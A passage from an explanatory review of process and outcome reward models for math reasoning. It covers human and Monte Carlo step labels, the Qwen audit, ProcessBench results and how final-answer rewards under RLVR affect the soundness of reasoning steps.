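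### The same solutions with different labels

To measure what step labels contribute, Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment using models pretrained with about 200 times less compute. Human labels would have cost too much, so they labelled the solutions with their large PRM. A small generator produced between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and they trained three kinds of reward model on the same solutions with different labels.

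The table shows the labels for a four-step solution, assuming that the large PRM judges every step correctly.

| Solution | Final-answer check | Large PRM's verdict on the whole solution | Large PRM's step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake, right answer | Correct | Correct | Correct, correct, correct, correct |
| Mistake in step 3, right answer | Correct | Incorrect | Correct, correct, incorrect |
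| Mistake in step 3, wrong answer | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct, correct, incorrect |

The final-answer check and the whole-solution verdict both give one label per solution, but the final-answer check labels solutions with hidden errors as correct. Comparing reward models trained on each shows how much this mislabeling harms the reward model. The whole-solution verdict and the step labels come from the same judge and always agree on whether a solution contains a mistake. The step labels add only the position of the first mistake, so comparing reward models trained on these two kinds of label shows how much the position helps.

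When each reward model chose from 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Training on whole-solution verdicts also worked noticeably better than training on final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving exact figures.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" argues that the whole-solution verdict is the fairer baseline because MATH overstates the problem of hidden errors compared with other domains. But a developer can get that verdict only from a judge that can already assess steps, so the final-answer check is the more realistic alternative for someone deciding whether to pay for step labels at all.

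Labels produced by a model may be more consistent than human labels, and may be easier for a smaller model of a similar design to learn. The same number of human labels might therefore help less than the experiment suggests.

The researchers also used this setup to test their way of choosing solutions. They filled 80% of a training set with convincing solutions that reached wrong answers, and the rest with the most convincing remaining solutions. They estimate that labelling these solutions was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random ones. While collecting PRM800K, they had also retrained the model that chooses the solutions, but they could not show that this helps. Retraining was unstable in the small experiment, and the resulting reward models were no better.

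Lee and colleagues later compared ORMs and PRMs built on the same base models and trained on PRM800K, and the PRM again did better on mathematics. In a separate test across 14 subjects, the two did about equally well. The step labels for that test came from a language model. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of PRM800K's step labels, the PRM did much worse, so the tie could be due to poor labels as well as to the change of subject. Lee and colleagues also found that PRMs had more trouble with long solutions.

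### Why the position of a mistake might help

Lightman and colleagues explain the PRM's advantage by credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of an attempt caused its result. If the training label shows only that a ten-step solution failed, the ORM has to infer from many other examples which step caused the failure. This is especially difficult on hard problems, where most solutions fail and one more failure gives little information. Step labels show where the first mistake is.

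Locating the first mistake in a solution can provide much more information than learning only that the solution is wrong. If 95% of the solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that a particular one is wrong provides −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits of information. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, learning its position provides another log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Not all of this information will help the reward model with new problems.

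The small experiment supports this explanation, since adding the position of the mistake improved the results. The breakdown by difficulty supports it less clearly. The PRM led in every group, though one might expect only a small lead on easy problems if the benefit is greatest on hard ones. The explanation could still be right, because an ORM that learns less from hard problems may also judge easy ones less well.

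The credit assignment explanation also has to fit DeepMind's finding that the PRM and the ORM gave similar rates of wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues think the rates were similar because of the amount of data. In their small experiment, a little process supervision gave about the same results as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better than outcome supervision as the number of labelled solutions grew. DeepMind's PRM had human labels for only 1,560 solutions, while its ORM could learn from hundreds of thousands.

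This is plausible, but the two studies also used different problems. GSM8K solutions are short, which makes it easier for an ORM to identify bad steps. DeepMind's ORM agreed with human step labels 85% of the time without training on any, so step labels may have helped less on GSM8K than on MATH.

### Right answers with unchecked steps

Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. On MATH, 21.8% of the solutions chosen by the PRM had wrong answers, compared with 27.6% of those chosen by the ORM. The share of solutions with sound reasoning is unknown for both.

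If the PRM only moved errors instead of reducing them, the share of all problems with hidden errors would have to be 5.8 percentage points higher with the PRM than with the ORM. That seems unlikely for a scorer that learned to penalise bad steps, but the published results can't rule it out.

Hidden errors were common enough on MATH to matter. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes a manual check of 100 solutions from a 62-billion-parameter model. About 8% of the right answers relied on incomplete or incorrect reasoning, and 30% did at the hardest level. The rate was also about 30% on a group of problems where majority voting failed and only one of 256 attempts had the right answer.

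That last figure matters because a good reward model helps most when it finds right answers that the generator rarely produces. Lightman and colleagues give the example of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator succeeded in 0.1% of its attempts, about two in 1,860, and the PRM chose a valid derivation of the answer, −√3. But they describe their successful examples as cherry-picked, so these can't show how often the PRM's choices are sound.

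Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions that reward models had helped to choose. A PRM guided the search for solutions to 100 MATH problems, and an ORM chose among complete solutions to problems from AIME, a harder competition. In both cases, the share of problems with a right answer and acceptable reasoning generally rose as the language models generated more solutions, but hidden errors remained. The study used different problems for the two reward models, so it can't show which one lets more hidden errors through.

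Grading by final answer can also make a PRM look worse than it is. If a PRM rejects a right answer because of a wrong step, the grading counts the rejection as a mistake. Lee and colleagues found that PRMs did poorly on solutions with at least one wrong step and a right answer, which made up 15.3% of the solutions they examined. They say the model recovered from an error in these cases, but their criterion doesn't require any later step to correct it. In some of these apparent failures, the PRMs may therefore have correctly detected a hidden error.

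Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the generator. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions can already exploit a reward model's errors, since a wrong solution is chosen if it scores highest. Reinforcement learning could exploit those errors more, and the study can't show whether the PRM would still identify bad steps if it were used that way.

### The "negative alignment tax"

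An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Since it also gave better results, they conclude that it has a "negative alignment tax", which could encourage developers to adopt it. In its announcement, OpenAI qualified this with "at least in the math domain".

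The study shows that a PRM can find more right answers than an ORM when choosing among solutions to mathematics problems. This supports the claim about performance, but the study gives much less support to the claim about safety. OpenAI's announcement describes process supervision as training a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse, but the generator in this study never received a reward from the PRM. The researchers also did not check whether the PRM's choices had better reasoning than the ORM's when both had the right answer. They therefore did not measure the safety benefit that would make process supervision a negative alignment tax.

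The comparison also leaves out the cost of labelling. A program could label the ORM's solutions by checking their final answers, but the PRM needed people to judge hundreds of thousands of steps. A developer might be reluctant to pay for that work even if the resulting model is more accurate.

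## Step labels computed from final answers

Paying people to judge every step is too expensive for many developers. Seven months after OpenAI published its results, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) described a way to label steps without annotators, using only a language model and problems with known answers. Researchers call the method Monte Carlo estimation, after a family of random-sampling techniques. Many later process reward models (PRMs) learned from such labels.

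### Labelling a step with eight continuations

*Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". The estimate comes from a second model, called the completer, which takes the problem and the solution up to the end of that step and writes eight continuations. A program then checks their final answers. The hard label is 1 if any of the eight answers is right and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the share of right answers.

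Suppose Tom buys four boxes of six eggs and breaks three, and the problem asks how many whole eggs he has. A solution begins with "4 × 6 = 26". In five of eight continuations, the completer subtracts 3 from 26 and answers 23. In the other three, it redoes the multiplication and correctly answers 21. The wrong step gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 3/8.

A correct step can get a low label if the rest of the problem is hard. Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are not divisible by 2, 5 or 7. A solution begins by correctly stating that 500 of the numbers are divisible by 2, 200 by 5 and 142 by 7. The completer must then correct for numbers that belong to more than one group, including 14 that belong to all three. If it omits the correction for those 14 every time, all eight continuations give 357 instead of 343, and both of the step's labels are 0.

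Both mistakes follow from the same formula. If each of the eight continuations has a probability p of reaching the right answer, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. When the completer can recover from a wrong step one time in ten, that step has a 57% chance of a good label. With 64 continuations, the chance would be over 99%. When the completer succeeds from a right step only one time in 20, that step has a 66% chance of a bad label. Sampling more continuations therefore mislabels fewer right steps but more wrong ones.

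*Math-Shepherd* reports signs of this in a comparison with human labels for 160 GSM8K steps. With four continuations per step, the hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time. With more continuations they matched less often, which the paper attributes to wrong steps getting good labels. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones, but PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

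The 86% came from a completer that had already trained on the problems it was labeling. When the researchers removed those problems from a completer's training data, its labels became much less accurate.

The full *Math-Shepherd* dataset has labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. The PRM trained on these labels chose among 256 solutions to each test problem, all written by a 70-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500, it chose a right answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 39.4% for majority voting. It also did better on MATH than a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels. *Math-Shepherd* attributes this to having four times as much data, and to a mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions that OpenAI's labellers had judged and the solutions in this test. Monte Carlo labels thus looked both cheaper and better than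 human labels, but the test graded only the final answers.

### Correct steps and promising steps

Monte Carlo labels measure a step's value rather than its correctness. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish a reward model, which evaluates the current step, from a value model, which predicts future success.

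*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* argues that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues from it. The step "4 × 6 = 26" is always wrong, but its Monte Carlo label can change with the model that completes the solution.

Predicting whether a step will lead to a correct final answer is useful when a system searches for a solution one step at a time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that value models suit this kind of search better than PRMs do. But the prediction is a poor substitute for a correctness check when a developer wants to know whether the reasoning is sound.

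Monte Carlo estimation labels every step, but its only evidence of correctness comes from final answers. At the last step, the solution already contains its answer, so the completer has nothing to add and the label is the same as the final-answer label used to train an ORM. If a solution reaches the right answer despite an error, its last step therefore gets a good label. Its earlier steps probably do too, since the solution itself shows that the right answer can be reached from them.

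### The Qwen team's audit

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, first built PRMs using the *Math-Shepherd* method on a much larger scale. They used about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions per problem and eight continuations per step. On average, none of these PRMs chose right answers more often than majority voting did.

To find out why, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each of four datasets. Two were *Math-Shepherd*'s dataset and PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human labels. The other two contained the same 860,000 solutions, labelled once by Monte Carlo estimation and once by a larger language model that judged each step directly.

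They tested each PRM in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM chose one of eight solutions to each problem in seven mathematics benchmarks, and only the final answer counted. The other test was ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' set of expert-labelled solutions, in which a scorer must find the first wrong step or accept the whole solution. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. A scorer that accepts everything would get 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, so its F1 would be 0.

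| Source of the labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Of the four PRMs, the one trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels was the best at choosing right answers, but the one trained on human labels was much better at finding wrong steps. Majority voting, which needs no reward model, scored 66.2% in the best-of-8 test, higher than all four PRMs.

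The Monte Carlo PRM's one-point lead in best-of-8 is weaker evidence than the human-label PRM's 16-point lead on ProcessBench. The best-of-8 lead comes mostly from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the Monte Carlo PRM scored 41.9% and the human-label PRM 37.1%. On the other six benchmarks, they were within a point of each other. The ProcessBench gap is largest on the two Olympiad-level sets, while on GSM8K the Monte Carlo PRM had the higher F1, 74.0 compared with 68.2. The safest reading is that the two PRMs were about equally good at choosing answers, but the Monte Carlo PRM was much worse at checking steps on hard problems.

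The human and Monte Carlo datasets also contain different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The comparison with the language-model judge avoids this problem because only the labels changed. The judge's labels raised F1 from 40.1 to 46.5 and lowered best-of-8 accuracy from 65.9% to 65.3%. These differences are in the same direction as those between the human and Monte Carlo datasets, but smaller.

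### Why the answer test missed the difference

Best-of-8 grades only the final answer, so it can penalise a PRM for rejecting a solution that has a faulty step but a correct answer, and reward a PRM that misses the faulty step and chooses that solution.

Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning are common on hard problems, and make up about half of the right-answer solutions in the hardest part of ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues also found more faulty reasoning on harder problems when they had people check right-answer solutions from the model that generated solutions for their best-of-8 test.

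They then tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located about 19 of the errors, and the same model trained on human labels located about 174 (both counts are calculated from the reported percentages).

The first of these PRMs fails to detect nearly all the hidden errors. A developer who used it to check solutions would see right answers with apparently sound steps and conclude that hidden errors were rare. Training a model against such a scorer raises further problems, which a later section covers.

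### How a step scorer becomes an answer scorer

Zhang and colleagues found that four public PRMs, including *Math-Shepherd*'s, each gave the lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the final answer. A solution's overall score is commonly the product or the minimum of its step scores, so the lowest step score has the most influence. These PRMs were therefore often ranking solutions by how plausible the answer looked.

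That 40% share is higher than expected from a scorer that detects mistakes. Solutions in ProcessBench average about five to nine steps, so if the lowest scores were spread evenly, about 11% to 20% of them would fall on the last step. Zheng and colleagues also found that many first errors occur within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH. The comparison is rough because the 40% includes fully correct solutions, which have a lowest-scoring step even though they contain no mistake.

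Zhang and colleagues blame the habit of developing PRMs to do well in best-of-N tests, which reward right answers regardless of the steps. This explanation is plausible, but they did not train the same PRM with and without this goal. The labels alone could produce the same effect, because the last step is labeled only by whether the answer is right.

How developers combine the step scores can add to the shift. Multiplying them, as OpenAI did with its PRM, makes little sense for Monte Carlo scores, because they all estimate the same thing, the chance of a correct final answer. If a PRM puts that chance at 0.8 after each of five steps, the product is 0.33, even though the estimate never changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using only the last score for such PRMs, but acknowledge that this departs from the purpose of a PRM.

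Their evidence for the recommendation is mixed. In their main comparison, the last score worked best for PRMs with Monte Carlo labels. But in their appendix, which covers three public PRMs trained in the *Math-Shepherd* way, the last score did worse than the product every time, by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

An ORM can check steps better than some PRMs. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen's 72-billion-parameter ORM each solution one step at a time and used its scores to locate the first error. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 38.9, whereas three public PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels scored between 26.6 and 31.5. Those PRMs are much smaller, so the result is weak evidence about the two methods in general, but it shows that you can't reliably tell what a reward model can detect from whether it is called an ORM or a PRM.

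### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues combined Monte Carlo estimation with a language-model judge to get better labels without hiring annotators. They kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step, or both found no error. This removed about 60% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and clearly better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

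The filter works because the two methods can fail for different reasons. The completer may repair a wrong step that the judge flags, and the judge may miss a mistake that the completer never repairs. The two can still agree on a wrong label, for example if the judge misses a mistake that the completer can repair.

Before filtering, PRMs trained on hard and soft labels performed about the same, but afterwards those trained on hard labels did much better. Zhang and colleagues point out that a correct step often has a soft label below 1, which makes it harder for the PRM to tell good steps from bad ones. An estimate from eight continuations is also noisy. If the true success rate is 50%, its standard error is about 18 percentage points.

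Qwen researchers started with 3 million samples and kept 1.5 million to train their final PRMs. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, higher than the 61.2 of the larger model used as the judge. In best-of-8 it scored 67.6%, ahead of majority voting. Better labels thus improved both error detection and answer selection, so a PRM does not have to sacrifice one for the other. These results should be read with some caution because Qwen researchers also built ProcessBench, and many of its solutions come from Qwen models.

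The 72-billion-parameter version allows a more direct comparison between scoring steps and scoring answers, because Qwen's ORM is the same size. The PRM's F1 on ProcessBench was 78.3, about twice the ORM's 38.9, but the two were almost equally good at choosing answers. The PRM led by 69.3% to 68.9% when choosing from 8 solutions, and the ORM led by 60.5% to 59.2% when choosing from 64 on a partly different set of benchmarks. The PRM may have chosen more solutions with sound reasoning, but the researchers did not have people check the chosen solutions.

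### Scorers that approve too easily

The two accuracies that make up F1 show whether a scorer misses errors or rejects good solutions, which F1 alone does not. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the four PRMs in the Qwen comparison had the following accuracies.

| Source of the labels | First error located (%) | Sound solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 4.0 | 95.0 |
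| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 12.1 | 54.4 |
| Language-model judge, same Qwen data | 22.3 | 95.4 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 29.8 | 86.3 |

The first PRM approved almost everything. The second found few errors and still rejected nearly half of the error-free solutions, so Monte Carlo labels do not always make a PRM lenient. If the completer often fails on hard problems, many correct steps get labeled as incorrect, and the PRM may learn to reject such steps.

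In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether scorers can detect particular kinds of mistake. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert flaws such as contradictions, missing conditions, circular reasoning and false statements stated confidently. Volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 test cases and judged over 92% of the changes valid.

Human testers scored 83.8 overall on this benchmark. The best of 14 open PRMs, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model, scored 68.2, and the average was 57.7. The benchmark includes 165 cases with error-free alternative solutions, on which the PRMs averaged 95.3. One public PRM with Monte Carlo labels scored 99.8 on these cases but only 54.2 overall. A scorer can do well on error-free solutions just by approving them, so this pattern fits a bias towards approval.

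Some of the low scores partly reflect how Song and colleagues define a flaw. They count redundant steps as flaws even though such steps can be correct, so a PRM trained to judge correctness can't be expected to reject them. The average score in that category was only 50.5. The average for missing conditions was also low, at 54.4, and failing to flag those is harder to excuse.

Even a good PRM may be of limited help in finding flawed solutions with right answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged 26.28% of a Qwen model's right-answer solutions to be flawed. The researchers ranked all the right-answer solutions using Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, the one trained with consensus filtering. Discarding the lower half removed 65.88% of the flawed solutions.

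Out of 100 right-answer solutions, the filter keeps 50, of which about nine are flawed. This lowers the trace error from about 26% to 18%, but it also discards about 33 sound solutions. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50% of the flawed solutions. These figures also depend on Claude's judgement, which may sometimes be wrong.

### Cleaning the labels

Several groups have tried to correct Monte Carlo labels rather than replace them. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared the first error marked by these labels with the one marked by ProcessBench's experts. Some labels were too early, mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved. Others were too late, because the completer could repair the first mistake but not the later ones that followed from it. For a Qwen completer, late labels occurred mainly on problems that it usually solved.

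Ding and colleagues therefore adjust for the completer's ability. They estimate how often it solves the problem from the beginning and divide a step's success rate by that figure, capping the result at 1. If a completer solves a problem half the time and succeeds in three of eight continuations from some step, the label rises from 0.375 to 0.75. They apply adjusted labels to steps near the apparent first error, where Monte Carlo estimation is most likely to be off by a step or two. Steps further back keep their hard labels.

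Ding and colleagues report that their approach raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. With data from a completer of only 1.5 billion parameters, their PRM performed about as well as one trained on PRM800K's human labels, and it did better once they added data from two larger completers. Labelling with the small completer took only 6% of the computation of ordinary Monte Carlo labelling, partly because they do not check each step when a solution correctly answers a problem that the completer usually solves. Instead, they label every step in these solutions as correct. Few of these solutions contain errors, but any wrong steps in them enter the training data labelled as correct.

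*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses a language model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If it does, the continuation no longer counts as a success for that step. In the egg example, this would remove all three successes and correctly label "4 × 6 = 26" as bad.

The researchers compared the computed labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Ordinary hard labels matched 61% to 67% of the time, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. *Math-Shepherd* reported a much higher match of 86%, but on easier problems. Larger models did not consistently produce better labels. Removing the repaired successes raised the match to between 67% and 71%, but many labels were still wrong.

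Training on the corrected labels increased F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. The researchers then retrained the PRM several times, each time replacing labels that differed sharply from its predictions, and F1 rose to 57.4. Best-of-8 accuracy also rose, from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%). Replacing labels this way could also reinforce the PRM's own mistakes, because it relies on the PRM being right more often than the labels being replaced.

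Direct judgements of steps still appear to matter. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels instead of real step annotations. Qwen's PRM, which was trained with far more step-level supervision than the others in the comparison, scored highest.

### Finding where an error began

A mistake may not become noticeable until some steps after it occurs. Suppose a solution assumes without justification that a triangle has a right angle. The next step applies Pythagoras' theorem correctly, and the step after that derives a side length that contradicts the problem. A checker that accepted the assumption might report the contradiction as the first error, although the mistake occurred two steps earlier.

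A PRM is prone to this because it scores each step using only the problem and the steps up to that point. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called PRO that also uses later steps. It prompts a language model to check whether each part of a solution follows from the parts before it and provides a valid basis for the parts after it. If a part passes the first check but fails the second, the model examines that part in smaller pieces. It then lists up to five possible origins of the error, rewrites each one and checks whether the inconsistency disappears.

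The benefit is clearest on long problems, where errors have more room to spread. On an artificial arithmetic task, PRO scored 98.4% on the shortest problems, while a method that checks only in the forward direction scored 99.4%. On the longest problems, PRO scored 56.5% and the forward method 46.6%. On GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench, the results depended on the checking model. With one Qwen model, both methods located 68.1% of the errors. With a larger one, PRO located 76.8% and the forward method 71.0%, but PRO accepted only 90.7% of the correct solutions, compared with 97.4% for the forward method.

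Wang and colleagues also tested 450 medical reasoning traces, some with deliberately inserted errors. With the smaller Qwen model, PRO located 40.0% of the errors and accepted 71.1% of the correct traces, while the forward method located 27.6% and accepted 81.8%. If half of the traces contained errors, as the percentages suggest, PRO located 28 more errors than the forward method but also wrongly rejected 24 more correct traces.

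## Training on final answers alone: what happens to the steps

Human step labels are expensive, and labels computed from final answers often miss faulty steps. Many developers use neither. Instead, they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model is rewarded when a program finds that its answer matches the known one. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 this way. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of the errors such programs make, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that RLVR now underlies most open reasoning models.

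Developers would have little reason to pay for step labels if rewarding final answers also made the reasoning sound. DeepMind's 2022 comparison gave some reason to doubt that it does, since its most outcome-based model had hidden errors in its reasoning on 15.1% of problems. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for final-answer training in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that answer rewards also improve the reasoning, and that the usual way of measuring progress hides this.

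### Right answers from many attempts

The usual measure is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem has the right answer. Earlier in 2025, Yue and colleagues had used it to compare base models with the same models after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues suggested that a base model can already produce all the correct lines of reasoning, and that RLVR only makes it produce them more often, with some loss of variety.

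Wen and colleagues object that Pass@K also counts lucky answers. For example, answers on AIME, a high-school math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model that writes poor reasoning but makes varied guesses could therefore score well.

Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the written steps.) Suppose a model writes G solutions to a problem, of which C have the right answer and D have both the right answer and correct reasoning. Then:

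Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

If four of eight solutions have the right answer but only one of those four also has sound reasoning, Pass@2 is 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 25%. With K = 1, CoT-Pass@K is the share of sound solutions. With large K, it measures whether a model can ever solve a problem soundly, which may be weak evidence about its typical solution.

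### The same model before and after training

Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it by rewarding right answers, using a method similar to GRPO. They tested both on five mathematics benchmarks with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

People could not read that many traces, so the researchers used a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. They told it to look for missing steps and errors of calculation, logic and concept, even where the answer was right. It checked each trace three times. The researchers calculated the results under three separate rules, under which a trace had to pass at least one check, a majority or all three.

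They found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues on Pass@K, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. They plot the results as curves without listing the values. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised those answers.

The other benchmarks gave weaker results. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model could already solve most problems soundly within a few attempts, which left little room for a difference. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training problems were all math problems with whole-number answers.

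The new measure excludes solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps, as one of the base model's solutions did. Each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue with equal probability, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. The model counted the suitable colourings with zero to four blue corners as 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46. The correct counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22. Three of the model's five counts were wrong, but both lists add up to 115, so its final answer was right.

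Errors rarely cancel so exactly by chance, and this 2024 problem may have been in the model's training data. In another problem from the same year's competition, the model had to find a distance inside a tetrahedron. It wrote some formulas, then gave the right number as the result of a calculation it didn't show.

### Hidden errors during training

Wen and colleagues repeated the training to see when the reasoning improved. Their run took over two weeks on 32 graphics processors and reached about 44% accuracy on single attempts, short of the 50% the original developers reported.

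The researchers sorted about 17,000 training questions into easy ones, which the base model had solved at least once in 64 attempts, and hard ones, which it had not. In both groups, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose throughout training. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 training steps. Trace error therefore fell, even though the reward depended only on final answers.

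The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell slowly. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still had flawed reasoning. On hard questions, the share of answers that were correct grew faster than the share that were both correct and soundly reasoned.

Hidden errors can become more common in such a run even while trace error falls. In an invented example, right answers on hard questions rise from 5% to 30%, and trace error falls from 80% to 60%. Sound solutions rise from 1% to 12% of all attempts, but hidden errors also rise, from 4% to 18%. The model reasons better than before, but users also see more right answers with bad explanations.

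### How much the judge matters

All these results depend on an 8-billion-parameter judge. Wen and colleagues checked its decisions by hand on some of the hardest problems and found that at least one of their three acceptance rules classified each difficult case correctly. This finding is weaker than it sounds because, whenever the three checks disagree, the most lenient rule accepts the trace and the strictest rejects it, so one of them must be right.

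Repeating the check also helps less because a model that reads the same trace three times is likely to miss some of the same errors each time. If each check passed 20% of faulty traces and the mistakes were independent, only 0.8% of faulty traces would pass all three. More would pass if the mistakes overlapped.

False approvals matter more when K is large. If a base model gives 200 right answers to a problem by faulty reasoning, and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each one, it has an 87% chance of approving at least one. This would favour whichever model reaches more right answers by faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that this was the base model on AIME, so false approvals would tend to shrink the gap they report.

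False rejections could enlarge the gap between the base and trained models. The judge counts missing steps as errors, which is stricter than the "major mistake" rule in DeepMind's study, so a base model that writes short solutions may lose points for omitting steps it would have got right. People would need to check the rejected base-model solutions to measure how much of the gap, if any, comes from the trained models' fuller explanations. The researchers acknowledge that the study using this judge also covers only mathematics and very few trained models.

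### Why answer rewards can favour sound steps

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning when the reward depends only on the answer. Their main assumption is that a sound trace is more likely than a faulty one to give a right answer. They also assume that GRPO compares enough solutions to each problem for the averages to be reliable, and that some of these solutions are right and some wrong.

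The average reward for the group is then pα + (1 − p)β. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected advantages are:

sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

faulty traces: −p(α − β) / σ

The first is positive and the second negative, so training should make sound traces more common. The earlier example of 100 attempts, with 60 sound solutions, 10 hidden errors and 30 wrong answers, gives α = 1, β = 0.25 and p = 0.6. These values give the following advantages.

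| Kind of solution | Number | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 60 | +0.65 |
| Right answer with a hidden error | 10 | +0.65 |
| Wrong answer | 30 | −1.53 |

The 40 faulty traces have an average advantage of −0.98, as expected from the proof, but the negative average comes entirely from the traces with wrong final answers. GRPO rewards faulty traces that reach the right answer as much as it rewards sound solutions.

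The proof therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title claims. Suppose training made every right-answer solution more common by the same factor until no wrong answers were left. Of every 100 solutions, about 86 would be sound and 14 would be hidden errors. Sound traces would be more common than before, but so would hidden errors, and trace error would still be 14.3%. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but in this example it rises from 0.25 to 1, because the only faulty traces left are those with right answers.

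In their own training run, trace error did fall, so something beyond the proof must have helped, probably that the model learns habits that carry over between problems. In another of the AIME solutions, the base model assumed that a rhombus was a square and happened to get the right answer. The same assumption would give wrong answers to most other rhombus problems, so training on those would discourage it. DeepMind's outcome reward model may have learned to penalise bad steps in a similar way.

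This mechanism works only if faulty habits usually lead to wrong answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a bias from the model's earlier training happens to produce right answers. Final-answer rewards would then reinforce the bias.

### A right answer as a false positive

When a program checks answers, a false positive is normally a wrong answer that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi point out that the definition depends on what the developer wants to reward. If the aim is valid reasoning, an accepted right answer with faulty steps is also a false positive.

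The same program can appear much more or less accurate depending on its aim. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers in mathematics have a precision of at least 99%, so nearly all the answers they accept are right. They more often err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected format. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Checkers do sometimes accept wrong answers, and one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

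If the aim is valid reasoning, even a perfect answer checker would accept every solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty steps. It would approve about 39% of the unsound solutions from DeepMind's most outcome-based model.

Gupta and Joshi measure a checker's usefulness for training by J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate). If mistakes are random, learning should slow as J shrinks, stop at J = 0 and go backwards below that. If the aim is valid reasoning, the false positive rate is β and the false negative rate is 1 − α, so J = α − β. The main assumption in the proof by Wen and colleagues is therefore equivalent to J > 0.

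The prediction about J holds for random mistakes, but an answer checker's mistakes aren't random. It accepts a faulty trace because the steps happen to reach the right answer, and this could cause trouble.

### Random and systematic mistakes

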